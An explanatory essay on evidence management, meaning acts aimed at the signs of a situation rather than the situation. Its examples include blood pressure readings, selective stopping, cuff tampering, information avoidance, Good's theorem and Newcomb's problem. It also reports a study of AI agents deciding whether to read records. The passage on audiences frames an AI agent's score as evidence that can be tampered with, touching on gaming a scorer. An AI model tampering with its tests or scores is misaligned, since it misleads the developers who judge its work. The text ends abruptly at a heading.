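# Actions taken to change one's own evidence in people, organizations and AI agents

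## What it means to act on one's own evidence

Evidence management is action aimed at the signs of a situation instead of the situation itself. A man who leaves a medical result unopened is managing his evidence, and so is a laboratory that repeats an assay until it passes. Psychologists and economists study parts of the subject as self-signaling and information avoidance, philosophers study it as self-deception, and people who have run bonus schemes with targets call it gaming. These groups seldom use the same terms, but one small medical example can introduce most of the terms needed.

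### A patient with an appointment

Suppose a patient has a blood pressure check in three months. At her last visit, her systolic pressure (the upper figure) was 145 millimeters of mercury (mm Hg). The US *Guideline for the Prevention, Detection, Evaluation and Management of High Blood Pressure in Adults* (Jones, Ferdinand and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold for hypertension at 130 and for its second stage at 140, so she would like a lower figure. She can exercise for the three months, sit very still before the measurement, skip the appointment, ask the nurse to repeat the reading until it is low, or bring a cuff that reads low.

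The underlying state is her usual blood pressure over months and years, which is what matters for her health. The reading on the monitor is a sign of that state, and she and her doctor take it as evidence. From it they form a belief, perhaps that she needs no medication. Normally influence runs one way, from the state to the sign to the belief. Exercise, which Jones and colleagues recommend as treatment, acts on the state. If it works, the reading falls because her pressure has fallen. The cuff changes only the sign, so the reading falls while her pressure stays the same.

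Evidence management is acting in order to change what evidence one (or one's assessor) will have, or how one will read it, beyond any effect on the facts and any use for later decisions. This definition excludes side effects. A woman who runs because she enjoys it also changes her next reading, but she doesn't run for that purpose. The definition also excludes treatment that works, because it changes the facts, and measurement that informs a later decision. Measurement changes one's evidence too, but nobody finds it suspect when a prescription depends on it.

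Before applying any of this, one has to decide which fact the evidence is supposed to show. A patient who sits quietly does lower her blood pressure for a while. But her doctor wants to detect what Jones and colleagues call her "true and usual" levels, and an accurate reading taken at an unusual time can be poor evidence of those.

### Routes to a better-looking result

A patient can produce a favorable reading by breathing slowly for an hour in the parking lot before every appointment and at no other time. The instrument is accurate and the reading is recorded honestly, but it comes from the calmest hour of her month. If she does this partly to give herself evidence of a trait or prospect she hopes to have, the act is self-signaling. Prelec (2011), in *Decision Analysis from a Neo-Calvinist Point of View*, describes such acts as giving good news about a personal state "even when such actions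 do not cause that state".

Skipping the check is a case of information avoidance, which means declining information that is available at little or no cost. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) calls it active if the person knows that the information exists and would avoid it even if it were free. The second condition is hard to judge in most real cases, because getting the information has some cost. A check takes up a morning, for example, and the paper adds that people may cite the cost to justify, even to themselves, a refusal that had other motives. People can also avoid information while appearing to seek it. The paper describes an experiment by Berglas and Jones in which some participants were told they had done well on a test whose questions were in fact insoluble, so they had reason to think their success was a fluke. Offered a choice of drugs before a second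 test, they were more likely than other participants to pick the one that would impair their performance. A bad score under the drug proves nothing about ability, and a patient who drinks two large coffees on the way to the clinic can dismiss a bad reading in the same way.

Repeating a measurement is harder to judge, because good practice demands it. Jones and colleagues consider a single blood pressure reading inadequate for clinical decisions and advise averaging at least two readings on each of at least two occasions. The problem arises when someone decides whether to keep measuring based on the results so far. If a patient's readings fall below a threshold one time in four, and vary independently, the chance of at least one low reading in six tries is 1 − 0.75⁶, or about 82 percent. Averaging all six would tell her roughly what her blood pressure is. If she instead stops at the first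 low reading and reports only that one, she is practicing selective stopping, which means ending an inquiry when the result is welcome and continuing it when it is not. *Fishing for Good News* (Chen and Heese, 2026) found this pattern in people who had a selfish option. They were more likely to keep gathering information after signs that the selfish choice would harm others, and more likely to stop after signs that it was harmless.

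Clinics can have good reasons to repeat only high readings. Kottke, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Association of an Automated Blood Pressure Measurement Quality Improvement Program*, analyzed about 1.5 million readings from 11 US clinics, where nursing staff were told to repeat any reading of 130/80 or above after a rest. Once the clinics had automated monitors, 69.9 percent of all readings were below 140/90, but 81.5 percent of the last readings of a visit were. Much of that gap is probably innocent, because rest lowers blood pressure and patients with high readings contribute more of them to the total. It is harder to explain why 138 appeared more often than expected, particularly as the last reading of a visit among patients with hypertension. Staff may have stopped once a reading fell below 140, or rounded to a number below it. Kottke and colleagues note that payment for meeting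 targets could encourage staff to record a figure that meets the goal, but no one can establish motive from clinic records.

The patient can also leave the figures alone and interpret them in her favor. She attributes a high reading to nerves but accepts a low one as her real pressure. Nerves do raise blood pressure, but she shows her bias by never asking whether a low reading might be a fluke. *An Agentive Non-Intentionalist Theory of Self-Deception* (Lynch, 2017) discusses an experiment by Liberman and Chaiken in which women read the same article linking caffeine to a breast disease. Those who drank two to seven cups of coffee a day were more skeptical of it than those who drank none, so the difference came from how they evaluated the article.

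People can also change the instrument that produces their evidence. *Effects of Cuff Size on the Accuracy of Blood Pressure Readings* (2023) reports a randomized trial with 195 adults in Baltimore. On average, a regular cuff gave systolic readings 3.6 mm Hg too low for people who needed a small cuff, enough to bring a reading of 142 below 140, and 19.5 mm Hg too high for people who needed an extra-large one. A patient who wants a low reading would therefore benefit from a cuff too big for her arm. If she knows this and brings one, she is committing measurement tampering, which is changing a sensor, test or record so that it shows a success that hasn't occurred. If a nurse uses the same cuff only because it was nearest, the low reading is an error, since nobody chose the cuff to change the result.

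The last chance to change evidence comes when someone reports it. *Terminal Digit Preference and Threshold Avoidance in Digital Blood Pressure Measurements* examined 911,500 values from women in pregnancy cohorts in five low- and middle-income countries. The records from Mozambique and Pakistan showed a clear shortage of values at the clinical thresholds. Repeating and averaging the measurements reduced the preference for certain final digits but did not eliminate the avoidance of thresholds. This is the expected result if people introduce the bias when they handle or write down the figure, though the pattern alone does not prove that they do.

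### Neighboring notions

Signaling overlaps with evidence management but is not the same thing. In economics, a signal lets another party learn something the sender already knows. A patient who sends her life insurer an accurate blood pressure reading is signaling, and the insurer can use the information. If she sends the reading from the oversized cuff, she is managing the insurer's evidence. Much evidence management has no outside audience, as when someone weighs himself only on good mornings.

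Wishful thinking doesn't require any action. The patient may simply come to feel that her blood pressure must be fine by now. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), philosophers disagree about where wishful thinking ends and self-deception begins, but one common view is that in wishful thinking a motive triggers the belief and the person plays no active part in forming it.

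Self-deception here means a state of belief. On the encyclopedia's minimal account, a person acquires and keeps a false belief because of some motive or emotion, despite evidence to the contrary, and may behave in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth. Evidence management can lead to that state. In one of the entry's examples, an official destroys the records of her illegal dealings and plants diary entries to cover them up, expecting to forget that she did so. When investigators arrive a year later, she consults the false diary and sincerely believes she is innocent. Her tampering was an act that preceded the self-deception by months. Often evidence management doesn't lead to self-deception. The patient with the oversized cuff, for example, may know that her blood pressure is high and want only to satisfy the insurer.

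### The basic test

One test of whether an agent is acting to change its evidence is whether it would still act the same way if the evidence stayed the same. Suppose a patient knows that the clinic's blood pressure monitor will display 145 whatever she does. If she keeps running, she is running for the health of her arteries, but she probably wouldn't bother with the special cuff or ask for a sixth reading. The test also works for the skipped check. Suppose she knows that the monitor is broken and the visit will produce no reading. If she now comes willingly for a flu shot booked at the same hour, she had been avoiding the reading.

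An act that someone would have done even if the reading could not change does not count as acting on one's own evidence. An act they would have skipped may not count either, because the definition makes two exceptions. The first is honest measurement. Nobody takes a reading that is certain to add nothing, but the reading serves a decision. The second is improving a reading by improving what it measures. A patient who exercises only because her blood pressure will be checked would have stayed on the sofa if the monitor were stuck at 145. But exercise improves the reading by lowering her blood pressure, which is how a target is supposed to work.

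Sitting still before a blood pressure reading because the protocol requires it is a good test case for these rules. *Measure Accurately*, from Target: BP, calls for more than five minutes of rest in a chair without talking, and no caffeine, exercise or smoking for at least 30 minutes beforehand. No one would insist on stillness if it made no difference to the reading, so the answer to the basic test is "no". But the rest makes the reading more useful for guiding treatment. Doctors learn what a given pressure means from clinical trials, which have long used a standardized procedure, and a reading taken just after running up the stairs would not be comparable. Sitting still for an hour in the parking lot without telling the doctor makes the reading less useful.

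A dieter who keeps no sweets at home is not managing her evidence. She would empty the cupboard even if doing so taught her nothing about her willpower, because she eats less when there are no sweets in the house. Golman and colleagues mention diners who may enjoy dessert more by avoiding the calorie count. Avoiding the count doesn't change the number of calories, so these diners are managing their evidence, though the term is not a criticism and their case is fairly harmless.

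The student who declines to see a grade until her exams are over is the hardest case to classify. Her refusal would be pointless if she were going to learn the grade before then anyway. Golman and colleagues accept that a student with performance anxiety may do worse after a poor practice test confirms her fears, and that a speaker may skip the video of an earlier talk to protect his confidence. They still class such cases as information avoidance, with a strategic motive. To the extent that the protection is real, these cases are not evidence management, because not knowing improves the performance itself. The student's refusal would look more like evidence management if the grade could have shown her which subject to revise, and even more so if she still hadn't looked at it a month after her last exam.

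### Awareness and audience

An agent can act on its own evidence without knowing that it is doing so. "In order to" means that the effect on the evidence explains the act, so the act would stop if it no longer had that effect. In an experiment by Quattrone and Tversky, people learned that keeping a hand in cold water for either a longer or a shorter time was a sign of a healthy heart, and most then changed their time in that direction. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010) argue in *Self-deception as self-signalling* that these people were manufacturing evidence rather than just interpreting it in a slanted way, and that a person can do this without being aware of trying. The agent also doesn't have to intend to deceive. On Lynch's account, people who deceive themselves do act intentionally, but they mainly intend to find the flaws in unwelcome evidence, which seems to them like diligence.

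The audience may be oneself, as in most of these cases, or a superior, such as the health system to which a clinic reports the share of its patients whose blood pressure is controlled. It may also be an automatic scorer, a program that checks results against a rule and has no beliefs to mislead. An AI agent here means a language model that calls tools, such as a program that runs tests or searches files, and receives their output before choosing its next step. Developers train or judge the agent by a score, which is a sign of good work just as a reading is a sign of blood pressure.

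## When managing evidence can and cannot pay

A patient who measures her blood pressure only in calm moments hopes to become more confident in her health. If she reasons well and remembers what she did, she should not expect this to work, because an agent who updates by Bayes' rule must expect its future belief to equal, on average, its present one. Turning down free information will not help her make a decision either, because free information never lowers the expected value of a later decision. Both results are theorems, so managing evidence can benefit someone only if a premise of the theorems fails or if they want something other than a higher average belief or a better decision.

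### Why the average belief stays put

Bayes' rule tells an agent how strongly to believe a hypothesis h after learning a result e. The new belief is P(h and e) / P(e), the share of cases with result e in which h is also true. Suppose an inquiry will give exactly one of the results e₁ to eₙ. The agent's average future belief is the sum of the beliefs it might reach, each weighted by the chance of reaching it. Multiplying a belief by its weight, P(e), cancels the division in Bayes' rule and leaves P(h and e). So the average is

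P(h and e₁) + P(h and e₂) + … + P(h and eₙ) = P(h),

because the results cover every case exactly once. P(h) is what the agent believed at the start.

The proof assumes that the agent knows how likely each result is, can tell which one it got, and updates on everything it learns. Salow's *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* sets aside two other ways to avoid the proof's conclusion. In one, the act of inquiring is evidence about h, as a decision to smoke is evidence about the future health of one's lungs. In the other, the agent loses information. For example, someone can ask a friend to tell her in a year that she is popular. If she has forgotten the request by then, the compliment will make her more confident that she is popular.

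### A laboratory that files the first pass

A laboratory tests batches of a drug, of which 80 percent are fit for sale. The test passes 95 percent of fit batches and 30 percent of unfit ones. After a single test, a pass should raise a reader's belief that the batch is fit from 0.80 to 0.76/0.82, or about 0.93, and a failure should lower it to about 0.22. Since 82 percent of batches pass, the reader's average belief after the test is 0.82 × 0.927 + 0.18 × 0.222, or 0.80, the same as before the test.

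Now suppose the laboratory practices selective stopping. It tests each batch up to three times, files the first pass and omits any earlier failures. If the runs are independent, a fit batch gets a pass 99.99 percent of the time (1 − 0.05³) and an unfit one 65.7 percent of the time (1 − 0.7³). The laboratory then files a pass for 93 percent of batches instead of 82 percent.

A reader who takes the pass for a single test moves to 0.93, as before. A reader who knows the rule moves only to 0.7999/0.9313, or about 0.86. If all three runs fail, the laboratory files the failures, and both readers conclude that the batch is almost certainly unfit. The informed reader's average belief is therefore still 0.80. The naive reader's average has risen to about 0.86, although the batches are no better. (It is a coincidence that this is so close to the informed reader's belief after a pass.)

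The harm comes from hiding the failures. Stopping early does none by itself, because a reader who sees every run can work out what each record is worth:

| Full record | Share of batches | Belief that the batch is fit |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on the first run | 82.0% | 0.93 |
| One failure, then a pass | 8.0% | 0.48 |
| Two failures, then a pass | 3.1% | 0.06 |
| Three failures | 6.9% | 0.001 |

A batch that passes after two failures has a 6 percent chance of being fit, yet in the laboratory's file it looks the same as a batch that passed on its first test. Salow gives an example of a stopping rule that looks rigged but isn't. Someone knows that a coin is either fair or biased toward heads, and tosses it until heads outnumber tails. Heads are sure to end up ahead, but a final count of 50 heads and 49 tails is evidence that the coin is fair.

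Selective stopping can benefit a laboratory even when the reader knows about it, if she acts on a threshold. Suppose a buyer accepts any batch that she thinks is at least 85 percent likely to be fit. With one honest test per batch, she accepts 82 percent of them. Under the three-run rule she accepts 93 percent, because a filed pass still raises her belief to 0.859. Her average belief must remain 0.80, so no procedure could bring her to 0.85 more than 0.80/0.85, or 94 percent, of the time. If the laboratory allowed a fourth run, a filed pass would bring her only to 0.84, and she would refuse every batch. Salow concedes a similar point about private inquiry. A person who cares only about having 0.9 support for the claim that she is popular can keep inquiring until she reaches that level and then stop. This improves her chances of getting what she wants without changing her average belief.

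### Why free information doesn't hurt a decision

Suppose that selling a fit batch earns the manufacturer $100,000, selling an unfit one loses $900,000, and scrapping a batch earns nothing. Without a test, selling loses $100,000 on average, so the manufacturer scraps everything and earns nothing. With one test, it can sell after a pass and scrap after a failure, which earns an average of $22,000 a batch. That $22,000 is the value of information, the expected gain from making a decision with an observation rather than without it.

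The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this value is never negative if the observation is free. An agent that decides now has to pick one act to cover every result the test might have given. If it looks first, it can pick the best act for each result, and nothing stops it from picking the same act every time, so it does at least as well. Let g(e, a) be the probability of result e times the expected value of act a given e. Then

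Σₑ maxₐ g(e, a) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ g(e, a),

with the value of looking first on the left and the value of deciding now on the right. The two are equal only if some single act is best whatever the result. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare the agent to a government that can either impose one tax regime on the whole United States or choose the best regime for each state. The idea is older than Good's proof: Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reports that Frank Ramsey sketched a version of it on two manuscript pages in the 1920s.

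David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments is more general. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), he calls one experiment more informative than another if it lets a decision maker reach every level of risk that the other allows. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he showed that two ways of making this comparison agree even when the experiments have infinitely many possible outcomes. Every Bayesian decision maker can do at least as well with the more informative experiment, as QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains. An experiment that shows nothing is the least informative, and a file that omits failures is less informative than the full record.

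In the example, the full record is worth $22,000 a batch to the manufacturer. The laboratory's file is worth nothing to a manufacturer that knows the rule, because a filed pass raises its confidence in a batch only to 86%, and selling breaks even at 90%. It therefore keeps scrapping every batch. A naive manufacturer sells after every filed pass and loses about $38,000 a batch.

The theorem assumes that gathering evidence takes no time, effort or money, which is rarely true. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI agent that estimates how much the answer to a question would improve its final choice, subtracts a penalty for bothering the user, and stops when no question is worth asking. The agent matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. An agent that stops for this reason is saving effort rather than avoiding an unwelcome answer,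 since it would stop just as soon if it expected a welcome one.

Skyrms sets out the less obvious premises of Good's theorem. The observation must not change the facts it is about. Lighting a match to check that it is dry, as Costello does in an Abbott and Costello film, breaks this rule because the test uses up the match. The agent must also be certain that it will update correctly and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who updates correctly but then picks the worst act available. Finally, the proof assumes that the agent ranks acts by what they bring about, so it fails for an agent that ranks them by what they indicate. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" and then examines the proof's assumptions.

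### Beliefs people enjoy

Good's theorem assumes that beliefs matter only as guides to action, but people also enjoy some beliefs and dread others. The economist Botond Kőszegi has modeled patients who avoid the doctor because they fear how bad news would make them feel. Suppose a woman is calm as long as she thinks she is at least 75 percent likely to be healthy, and frightened otherwise. She now puts the chance at 80 percent, so she is calm. A conclusive test would have an 80 percent chance of leaving her calm and a 20 percent chance of frightening her. If the disease is untreatable, she is better off not knowing. Had she started at 70 percent, she would already be frightened, and the test would give her a 70 percent chance of relief.

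Her average belief is the same whether or not she takes the test. By avoiding it, she keeps her belief on the comfortable side of a threshold, much as the laboratory keeps its buyer's belief above 0.85. This form of evidence management gives her comfort. If a treatment exists, she has to weigh that comfort against the harm of going untreated.

Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker drop Bayes' rule as well in *Optimal Expectations* (2005). People in their model hold whatever beliefs give them the best balance between pleasant anticipation and sound decisions. A little optimism usually makes them better off, because the pleasure grows in proportion to the optimism, while a small departure from the best decision does almost no harm. The average-belief result doesn't apply to them, because their beliefs don't come from updating on evidence alone.

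### A later self with other preferences

*Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti, 2000) considers people who put extra weight on the present. Suppose a man will decide tomorrow whether to smoke, and he gives everything in the future half the weight of the present. Smoking would bring him pleasure worth 5 tomorrow and harm many years later. The harm is either 8 or 16, and he thinks these are equally likely.

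Today both the pleasure and the harm lie in the future, so he discounts them equally and would rather not smoke in either case. Tomorrow the pleasure will be immediate and the harm will count for half. If he still doesn't know how large the harm is, he will weigh the pleasure of 5 against half the expected harm of 12, which is 6, and abstain. If he has learned that the harm is 8, he will weigh 5 against 4 and smoke. So by today's standards, free information can only hurt him. This case violates the premise that he will later choose what he now considers best.

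His ignorance is a form of self-control rather than evidence management, since he wants it for its effect on a later decision. It isn't always wise. If the harm might have been as low as 2, he would want to smoke in that case even by the standards he holds today, and staying ignorant could keep him from doing so.

### Other people who react

Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that traders can be worse off if they learn an outcome before they trade. Suppose two farmers live in neighboring valleys and know that it will rain in only one of them. The harvest is worth 100 with rain and nothing without it. Both farmers prefer a certain 50 to an even chance of 100, so they agree to share. If they learn from a forecast which valley will get the rain before they sign, the farmer who lives there has no reason to share, and both have lost their insurance. Good's theorem assumes that an agent can choose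 from the same acts after looking as before. Here the contract is no longer available after the forecast, because the other farmer hears it too. If the two agree to ignore forecasts until they have signed, they are protecting the contract, which isn't evidence management either.

### An agent unsure what its evidence is

Salow asks whether a man who wants to believe he is popular, even if he isn't, can gather evidence in a way that he expects to support that belief. Derek Parfit thought something like this was possible: a person trying to believe in God might read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. Salow answers that a reader who knows how he chose a book already expects it to make a good case, so a weaker case than he expected counts against the conclusion. Jurors reason this way when they take into account that a prosecutor presents only incriminating facts. Salow grants that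 people often neglect how someone selected their evidence, so Parfit's method may well change what they believe. But then it works because they make a mistake, as the naive reader of the laboratory's file does.

This defense relies on what Salow calls the access principle, that one's evidence always settles what is and isn't part of it. Externalist philosophers deny this. On their view, a man who sees a red wall in good light learns that it is red. If he sees a white wall under a red lamp, he doesn't learn that it is red, but he also can't tell that he has missed anything. Salow describes how the man could use this to raise his expected confidence that he is popular. He asks a friend who knows the truth to paint a white wall red if he is popular, and otherwise to shine a red light on it. Then he looks. If he is popular, he gets proof of it, and if he isn't, he gets no evidence either way.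 If he starts with a belief of 0.5, his average future belief is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. The average-belief proof fails here because both of his possible bodies of evidence are compatible with his being popular, so the sum counts that case twice.

Salow considers it absurd that anyone could reassure himself like this, and concludes that the access principle is true. An externalist might reply that evidence a person doesn't know he has needn't change what it is rational for him to believe. Salow answers with a more elaborate case, in which the man gets some evidence that he is popular whether or not he is. The man would then know that his evidence had improved, so it would hardly be rational for him to ignore it.

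Gallow (2018), in *Updating for Externalists*, agrees that the recipe can't be rational but blames Bayes' rule. In Gallow's example, a friend hides a ball under the middle one of three cups if the agent is popular, and otherwise under one of the outer cups, chosen by a coin toss. The friend then lifts an empty outer cup. If the agent learns only that this cup is empty, and doesn't learn that this is what it learned, Bayes' rule raises its confidence that it is popular from 1/3 to 1/2, whichever outer cup was lifted. Further rounds raise it to 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9. Gallow proposes a different updating rule that prevents this increase and gives the same results as Bayes' rule whenever agents can tell what their evidence is.

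In *The Value of Biased Information*, Das (2023) keeps externalism and Bayes' rule, accepts that rational people can bias their own inquiries, and gives up the claim that free evidence is always worth having. Ahmed and Salow show how someone could lose money by taking free evidence. A clock has one hand, no markings and 60 possible positions, and a glance at it rules out all but the true position and its two neighbors. Two bets are for sale at 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the position is odd and the other paying $1 if it is even. Neither is worth buying before the glance. But the two neighbors are even when the true position is odd, and odd when it is even, so someone who then spreads his belief evenly over the three positions buys the losing bet every time. If he put 0.8 on the middle position, he would buy the winning bet, so the loss depends on a debatable account of what one learns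 from a glance.

Salow admits that the access principle faces a problem. A rational person can believe something false, and if only truths are evidence, he then lacks a piece of evidence without realizing it, which the principle seems to forbid. In *Elusive Externalism*, Salow holds that the principle is false but that rational agents can never suspect that they are exceptions to it. None of this helps the laboratory, because its readers can tell what is in the file.

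### When reading a record closes an option

In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) tested whether AI agents notice when looking changes what they can do. The agents played 60 short stories in which they could read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Reading only informed them under one rule, but under the "lock" rule it also prevented them from changing whatever they had read. In 30 stories, the best policy was to leave a certain record unread. In another 15, the agent had to read a key record that locked nothing it needed, and in the remaining 15, the key record locked something but was still worth reading. The stories were small enough for a program to compute the exact chance of success after every possible action, so Zhang could score each step against the best available action.

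In one story, a dragon dance takes place only if someone loaded the dragon's head onto a van and the troupe goes to the right gate. The agent can travel back in time and load the head. It needs to read the parade notice to learn which gate is right. It can also look at a photo of the storage corner taken after the van left, and there is a 70 percent chance that the photo shows the head. Under the lock rule, an agent that sees the head there can no longer load it, so looking at the photo cuts its chance of success from 100 to 30 percent.

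Declining to look is correct here because looking can prevent the change the agent needs, just as Costello's test used up the match. The agent is protecting a fact, not managing its evidence. If the photo came out blank but opening it still fixed the head in place, the agent would learn nothing from it and should still leave it closed.

Zhang ran five models on each story 12 times under each rule. In the 30 stories with a record best left unread, the results were:

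| Model | Read the harmful record (lock rule) | Read the same record when harmless | Success under the lock rule (best possible: 91%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 36% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 43% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 48% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 41% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 79% | 45% |

Haiku, Luna and Sonnet played almost perfectly when reading was harmless. They also seem to have understood the lock rule, because after a harmful read they nearly always either gave up the blocked change or tried it while predicting that it would fail, as Sonnet often did. But they didn't apply the rule before reading. In a story about calligraphy scrolls, Haiku worked out that traveling at once would succeed with probability 0.6 and that an unwelcome photo would make the task impossible. It read the photo anyway, which halved its chance of success.

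A note under every record, warning that reading it could make some changes impossible, cut harmful reads to 3 percent for Haiku, 6 percent for Luna and 1 percent for Sonnet, but hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's rate. The first three models still read nearly all the records they needed in those stories, so the note didn't make them avoid reading in general. The rates depend on wording. When Zhang paraphrased the lock rule, Sonnet's rate rose to 77 percent and Luna's fell to 25 percent.

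## Choosing an act for the news it brings

Good's theorem holds only for agents who rank their acts by their effects. Some philosophers think a rational agent should instead rank acts by what they indicate. If these philosophers are right, it can be rational to do something because it would be a good sign, even if it changes nothing that matters.

### Two ways to score an act

Let k stand for each way things might be that the agent's choice cannot influence. It might describe the agent's genes, or a prediction that someone made yesterday. Let u(A, k) be how good things will be, on average, if the agent does A and k is the case. Evidential decision theory scores an act by its news value:

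V(A) = Σₖ P(k | A) × u(A, k)

Causal decision theory scores it by its causal value:

U(A) = Σₖ P(k) × u(A, k)

The formulas differ only in the probabilities they use. P(k | A) is the probability the agent would give k after learning that it had done A. P(k) is the probability it gives k now, which is the same for every act. *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (Gallow, 2020) quotes the evidentialist Richard Jeffrey, who saw no real difference between preferring something as an act and preferring it as news, "for you make the news".

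The two scores usually favor the same act. For example, having exercised for three months is good news because exercise works. The scores differ when an act is a sign of something it doesn't cause.

### A habit and a disease with one cause

Suppose tea is harmless, but an inherited condition causes a craving for tea and, decades later, a kidney disease. Everyone with the condition gets the disease, and nobody else does. Forty percent of tea drinkers and 10 percent of abstainers have the condition. A woman who doesn't know whether she has it values a lifetime of tea at 5 and counts the disease as a loss of 100.

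The news value of drinking is 5 − 0.40 × 100, or −35. The news value of abstaining is −0.10 × 100, or −10, so by the evidential rule she should give up tea. To calculate the causal values, suppose she puts her chance of having the condition at 25 percent. Drinking then has a causal value of 5 − 25, or −20, and abstaining has a causal value of −25. Drinking comes out 5 higher whatever her present estimate is, because she already has the condition or lacks it, and she would enjoy the tea either way.

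Most people side with the causal rule here. *Egan and Agents* discusses a version by the philosopher Huw Price, in which a state that precedes migraine makes people eat chocolate. The paper treats it as clear that a migraine sufferer who loves chocolate has no reason to give it up. Abstaining from tea also fits the definition of evidence management. If the woman already knew from a genetic test whether she had the condition, she would learn nothing more by abstaining, and even an evidentialist would advise her to drink the tea.

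### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the best-known case in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. A player faces a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box. She can take only the opaque box or take both. Yesterday a reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both.

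Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, supposes that the predictor is right 90 percent of the time. The news value of taking one box is then 0.9 × $1,000,000, or $900,000. The news value of taking both is 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000, or $101,000. The causal value of taking one box is p × $1,000,000, where p is the chooser's present probability that the million is there. The causal value of taking both is $1,000 more, whatever p is. With these sums, the evidential rule favors one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time.

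Philosophers agree less about this case than about the tea. *Can you control the past?* cites a 2009 survey in which 31 percent of philosophers favored taking both boxes, 21 percent favored taking one, and 47 percent gave another answer.

In *Causal decision theory* (1981), David Lewis objected that in such cases the evidential rule "commends an irrational policy of managing the news" about things the agent can't control. He later compared this policy to the ostrich's. The player gives up $1,000 for a sign that she is rich, and the woman gives up tea for a sign that she is well.

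Evidentialists will also pay to avoid news. Wells describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the player may look inside the opaque box before choosing, but must pay a fee not to look. Once she has looked, her choice gives her no further evidence about the contents, so she will take both boxes. An evidentialist foresees this and treats looking as a sign that the box is empty. She would pay up to $799,000 not to look, which is the difference between the two news values, so Good's theorem fails for her.

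### Knowing one's own inclinations

The philosopher Ellery Eells replied that a self-aware evidentialist would drink the tea and take both boxes. The condition makes people drink tea by giving them a craving, and the woman can feel whether she has one. Suppose 45 percent of people with the craving have the condition, compared with 5 percent of people without the craving, whether or not they drink tea. (If seven in eight drinkers and one in eight abstainers have the craving, this produces the 40 and 10 percent above.) A woman who notices her craving already puts her chance of having the condition at 45 percent. Drinking then scores 5 − 45, or −40, and abstaining scores −45, so the two rules agree. Philosophers call this the tickle defense, because a feeling that comes before the choice already gives her all the evidence the choice would have given.

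The defense works when people can feel the relevant inclination and know what it means. Gallow gives three reasons why it doesn't always work. People may not have access to their own beliefs and desires. Even if they do, they may not know how these will produce a choice, so the choice can still surprise them. And someone who chooses without deliberating never takes the inclination into account, yet the evidential rule still classes the choice as rational or irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports Simon Huttegger's finding that the two rules can still disagree in Newcomb's problem if the predictor knows more than the agent about how the agent decides. It also reports Howard Sobel's complaint that even where the defense makes the evidential rule give the right answer, it does so for the wrong reason.

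### Why the causalists aren't rich

Other evidentialists accept that their rule favors one box and point out that people who follow it mostly leave with a million dollars, while causalists mostly leave with a thousand. This reply is incompatible with the tickle defense, under which evidentialists take both boxes and leave with a thousand too.

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis answered that "the riches were reserved for the irrational", so causalists never had a million to take. He admitted that this wouldn't persuade an evidentialist. A causalist thinks a good enough predictor could reward any sort of irrationality. But for an evidentialist, if a predictor credibly promises a fortune to people who make a certain choice, making it is excellent news and therefore rational. Lewis called the result a standoff, and Bales's *Richness and rationality* (2018) also concludes that the argument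 from riches doesn't settle the dispute.

Wells tries to break the standoff. He imagines a version of the game in which the million goes to people with blue eyes, who also happen to take one box. They get rich, but nobody would credit their choice. A fair contest would give everyone the same chances, so Wells constructs one. A fair coin decides whether a box holds a $6,000 check or a $4,000 bill, and the player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. An infallible predictor has guessed which she will do, and has set a light:

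| | He predicted she would take it free | He predicted she would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Check in the box | Light on | On or off at random |
| Bill in the box | On or off at random | Light off |

If she sees the light on, paying for the box is a sure sign that it holds the check, for a net gain of $3,000. Taking it free leaves a one in three chance of the bill and an average gain of about $2,667. If she sees the light off, taking the box free is a sure sign of the bill, a loss of $4,000, while paying loses about $3,667 on average. An evidentialist who looks will therefore pay $3,000 either way for a box she could have had free. Because she knows this, she pays a $2,000 fee to avoid seeing the light, takes the box free, and loses an average of $1,000 a game. A causalist looks, takes the box free, and gains an average of $1,000 a game.

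Arif Ahmed, the leading defender of the evidential rule, objects that the comparison is unfair because the two players start with different beliefs about what they will do later. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, replies that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where a causalist expects an empty box and an evidentialist expects a full one. In Weatherson's own game, which avoids the objection, an evidentialist averages 42 points and a follower of Gallow's version of the causal rule averages 127. But the evidentialist does better if one payoff drops from 400 to below 60, even though that payoff plays no part in the only decision on which the players differ. This is a good reason to distrust the argument from riches, whichever side uses it.

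*Can you control the past?* makes a better case for the evidential side. A computer program and its exact copy run in separate rooms with identical inputs. Each can send the other a million dollars or keep a thousand for itself. Under the causal rule, each should keep the thousand, since neither can influence the other. But they are certain to do the same thing, so if they send the money, each ends up with a million instead of a thousand. It also answers Lewis by arguing that if the world is deterministic, the future is as fixed as the past, and choosing is always partly finding out what was going to happen.

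### A prisoner who rigs a light

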